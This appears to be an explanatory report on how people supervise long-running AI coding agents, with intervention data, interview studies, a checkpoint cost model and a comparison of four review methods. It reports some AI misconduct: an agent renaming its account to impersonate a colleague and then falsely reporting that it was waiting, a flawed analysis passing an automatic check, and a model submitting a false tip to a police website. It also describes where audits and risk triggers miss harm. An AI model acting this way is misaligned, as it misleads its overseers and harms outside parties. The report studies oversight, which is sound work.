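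An agent can also do a lot of work in an hour. The online shop's payment system would take a person 80 hours to build and an agent five. At that speed, an agent does two working days of a person's work in an hour, and 19 minutes of attention has to cover all of it.

### How often people step in

Researchers at OpenAI still intervene often in agents' work. Over a recent six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If interventions came at random and a typical task would take a person six hours, there would be an average of at least one intervention per nine hours of human-equivalent work, and at most about 1% of 40-hour tasks would finish without any. But interventions probably cluster in the hardest tasks, so the share of long tasks that need none may be higher.

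The figures come from an AI classifier that read the sessions, and they leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. They don't show how long each intervention took, or which tasks would have failed without one. OpenAI says its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it gives no intervention rate for tasks of that length.

Customers delegate long tasks too. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request for work that a language model estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for work of more than one hour and 25.6% for more than eight hours. These are percentages of users, not requests, so someone who delegated one job of more than eight hours and a hundred small ones counts in all three.

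Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In early January 2026, only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes; the previous autumn, that threshold was 25 minutes. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures predate the current models.

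People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Users who approve each action in advance have less need to interrupt than those who let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

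People mainly use their attention to decide what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made around 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading all the output from a typical four-prompt session would take 40 minutes at 240 words a minute.

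### How people supervise in practice

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers supervised the agents mostly before and after a run. Before a run, they planned the work with the agent and set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They often split the job into small pieces that they could test separately.

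The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they did, they mostly skimmed its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. After each correction they felt they had to review all of it again, since the agent might have changed other parts. Many therefore took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan instead of its work, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed a summary of the changes. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, read every line of a feature written in it, found nothing that looked wrong, and released it.

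These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which finish quickly and are easier to review, so their habits may work less well for tasks that last days.

Keeping complete records of what an agent did isn't enough for oversight, because people may not have time to read them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The answer is just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read.

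Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its routine analyses. In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they retraced the agent's method.

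The laboratory also uses checks that take little attention. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plots the positions of the left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so a glance at the plot shows whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But a glance won't reveal that every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The laboratory examines runs after they finish instead of watching agents continuously, so the fieldwork is limited evidence about supervision during a run.

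### What a question costs

An agent can also ask for attention. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Each question takes the user's time and concentration, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. Too many questions can make people trust the agent less.

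Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much it helps agents to ask questions. They removed essential details from tasks that agents could normally complete, such as which file to use or what counts as a top customer. With all the details, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded at least once in three attempts on every task in one set of 100. With details missing, it succeeded on 47%, rising to 78% when it could ask a simulated user.

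A second experiment varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. Without questions, the model completed an average of 39.3% of each task's requirements.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
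| Very busy, to be interrupted only if necessary | 124 | 16.7 |

Most of the benefit came from the first extra questions. Suppose each question takes ten minutes of human time, including the time to return to interrupted work. Going from 124 questions to 186 takes about ten more hours and adds 6.6 points, equivalent to about 20 more completed tasks over 300 runs, at roughly half an hour each. Going from 186 to 266 takes another 13 hours and adds the equivalent of seven tasks, at almost two hours each. The second group of questions is worthwhile only if a completed task saves more time than that.

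The simulated user answered immediately and always knew the missing detail, and Pu and colleagues did not measure human time. With real users, waiting for an answer could take longer than giving one. If the shop's agent asks a question at six in the evening and the owner replies at nine the next morning, the delay is 15 hours, three times as long as the run. Asking everything at the start avoids the delay, but some questions come up only during the work. The agent could continue on a guess, at the risk of having to redo that part.

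### How often should someone check?

A simple model shows what the best time between checks depends on. Toby Ord has suggested that agents may have a roughly constant risk of failure for each hour's worth of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. If λ is the failure rate, the chance of completing t hours' worth of work without failing is

e^(−λt)

The half-life is the task length at which the agent's chance of success falls to 50%. It equals ln 2 / λ, where λ is the failure rate per hour of work. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours has a λ of 0.0173, or one failure for every 58 hours' worth of work on average. A constant failure rate is only an approximation. It implies that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, while benchmark results suggest a quarter.

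Suppose someone checks the work after every T hours' worth. Each check takes c hours and confirms a saved version to which the agent can return. If the agent fails, the failure is obvious at once, and the agent redoes everything since the last good checkpoint. On average, that is half an interval. Finally, suppose that an hour of checking costs as much as an hour's worth of lost work. The total cost per hour's worth of work is then about

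c/T + λT/2

Less frequent checks reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/λ)

With a half-life of 40 hours and half an hour per check, the best interval is about 7.6 hours. For the 80-hour payment system, the model gives these costs:

| Interval between checks | Hours of checking | Hours of work redone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
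| 2 hours | 20 | 1.4 | 21.4 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| 7.6 hours | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 16 hours | 2.5 | 11.1 | 13.6 |
| 40 hours | 1 | 27.7 | 28.7 |

The formula understates the loss from long intervals, since the agent can fail again while redoing the work. But checking twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises the total loss by only 25%.

Changing the assumptions has a larger effect:

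| Assumption | Best interval |
|---|---|
| As above | 7.6 hours |
| Failures stay hidden until the next check | 5.4 hours |
| The half-life is 160 hours instead of 40 | 15.2 hours |
| Lost work costs a tenth as much as human time | 24 hours |

If a failure stays hidden, the agent has to redo the whole interval instead of half of it, so checks should be more frequent. The number of checks needed is proportional to the square root of the agent's failure rate, so an agent that fails a quarter as often needs half as many checks. The last row may be the most realistic for software, because rerunning an agent usually costs much less than an hour of an engineer's time.

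### When each check means reading everything

A fixed half hour might be enough to run tests and look at a summary. If the reviewer has to read all the work since the last check, each check takes c + rT hours, where r is the reading time per hour's worth of work. The cost becomes

c/T + r + λT/2

The best interval is still 7.6 hours, because the reviewer reads the same total amount however often they check. But if reading takes 27% as long as the work would take a person, as in GDPval, it adds 21.6 hours for the payment system and brings the total to 32 hours. If checks had no fixed overhead, it would be best to read continuously, since frequent checks would catch failures sooner without adding any reading.

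The developers who reviewed everything again after each correction face a steeper increase. If every check covers the whole project so far, ten checks at eight-hour intervals mean reading 440 hours' worth of work instead of 80. At the same pace, that takes 119 hours. For a project of length L, the best interval is then

T = √((2c + rL)/λ)

or about 36 hours for the payment system. Reviewers can avoid most of this cost if software shows them reliably what has changed since the last check.

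All these intervals measure the amount of work, not how long the agent runs. The shop's agent does 7.6 hours' worth of work in about 28 minutes. A half-hour check after each 7.6 hours' worth of work would therefore require 63 minutes of attention for every hour the agent runs, more than three times the ceiling at OpenAI. To stay below the ceiling, the shop could check only once every 25 hours' worth of work. Checks and rework would then take a total of about 19 hours, up from 10.5.

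### When going back doesn't help

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that returning to a checkpoint is often not enough for an agent to recover, contrary to the model's assumption. An AI model annotated 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, it attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In those cases, someone has to change the plan or policy as well as restore the state.

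Errors also tended to enter early, half of them within the first 18% of the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. Most of the runs were short, but in an 80-hour project the same proportions would put the error at around hour 14 and the visible failure 54 hours later. This favors checking the plan before the agent starts and checking more often early in the run. Checkpoints for training, by contrast, have to be close enough together that the effects of each step can still be detected.

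A reviewer might have caught many of these errors. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

### Checking the actions that matter

Reviewers who check on a fixed schedule give every hour of work the same attention, although most actions are easy to undo. In the run with 98 actions, the agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Approving all 98 actions at 30 seconds each would take 49 minutes. A reviewer who approved only the two with outside effects would need one minute, or perhaps five if they looked up who should receive the message.

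Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 16 of the payment system's 2,000 actions would be irreversible. Reviewing those 16 for ten minutes each would take 2.7 hours, while approving all 2,000 at two minutes each would take 67 hours.

The savings depend on recognizing the right actions. If a program has a 90% chance of flagging each of the 16 actions, independently of the others, it has only a 19% chance of flagging them all. Anthropic's estimate is also limited because an AI model classified each action separately, without seeing what happened next.

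Reviewing only irreversible actions misses errors in the work itself. The agent that used one fly to represent a group changed nothing outside its workspace. The fault that makes the shop's payment system charge a customer twice would enter the code through ordinary, reversible edits. Putting the system into use is the action with consequences, and a reviewer would have to understand much of the preceding work to know whether to approve it.

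### Harm that takes weeks to notice

Some harmful actions look routine. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). The 81 days between the tip and the notice include both the time before anyone noticed and the time it took to report the incident.

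Submitting the tip was a single action, so a rule requiring approval for forms on outside websites could have stopped it. A check on whether the model had completed its task might have missed it, because successfully filling in a form can look like completing the task.

The longer a recurring fault goes unnoticed, the more damage it does. If the payment system double-charges five customers a day, comparing orders with payments daily limits the damage to about five customers. If the shop waits for the monthly accounts, the total is about 150, and after 81 days it is 405. Checking the agent more often during the build doesn't uncover the fault sooner if it appears only when real customers use the system, so people or automated monitors have to keep checking the results after the agent has finished.

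Random audits that cover only a small share of actions can take a long time to catch a harmful one. If auditors check 1% of actions and recognize every harmful one they see, the agent will have taken an average of 100 harmful actions by the time they catch one. That may be acceptable for badly worded emails but not for false reports to the police.

### Comparing four ways to supervise

For a rough comparison, the payment system example again uses invented figures: 2,000 actions, 16 of them irreversible, and 16 hours to test the finished system.

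| Method | Human time | What can happen before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 67 hours | Nothing, if the reviewer pays attention |
| Checkpoints every 7.6 hours' worth of work | 5 hours, or 27 if the reviewer reads everything | About 190 actions |
| Review triggered by risk | 2.7 hours | Any action that the trigger misses |
| Review at the end | 16 hours | All 2,000 actions |

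Approving each action gives the tightest control in theory, but a five-hour run then takes at least 67 hours of a person's time. Few people would keep that up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. Spending five seconds on each of the 2,000 actions takes about 2.8 hours. Carefully reviewing the 16 irreversible ones takes about as long and would probably prevent more harm.

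Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get more steps. Experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also take on more of the complex tasks.

Scheduled checkpoints limit how much work the agent can lose, but they can't undo an email it has already sent. Requiring review before risky actions covers these cases and takes little human attention. The shop can enforce it by withholding permission to send emails or move money until someone approves. This only protects against actions the shop has thought to restrict, and a flawed design may never trigger a review.

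Review at the end works well when the agent can't affect anything outside a test environment and a failed run is easy to repeat. It can also be enough when quality matters little. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes needed only for a demonstration, where the design wasn't important. If the payment system exists only as a test copy, starting again means losing five hours of running time and whatever time people spent on review. Reviewing only at the end could expose every customer to the agent's mistakes if it works directly on the live shop.

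The shop could combine the last three methods. Approving the irreversible actions, making short scheduled checks and testing the finished system would take about 24 hours in total, compared with 73 hours for a full review of the parts and how they fit together. Most of the code would go unread, however, so a shop that expects to maintain the system for years might still choose the fuller review.

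More reliable agents need less human time, but they can make it harder for reviewers to stay attentive. With a 40-hour half-life and a check every 7.6 hours, about one interval in eight contains a failure. If the half-life rises to 400 hours and the interval to 24 hours, only about one in 25 does. Passi and Singh warn that people can become complacent when an agent nearly always works. Mitchell and colleagues link this to a 1983 argument that automation weakens the skills people need when they have to take over. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. The check-interval model leaves out the human time these measures take.
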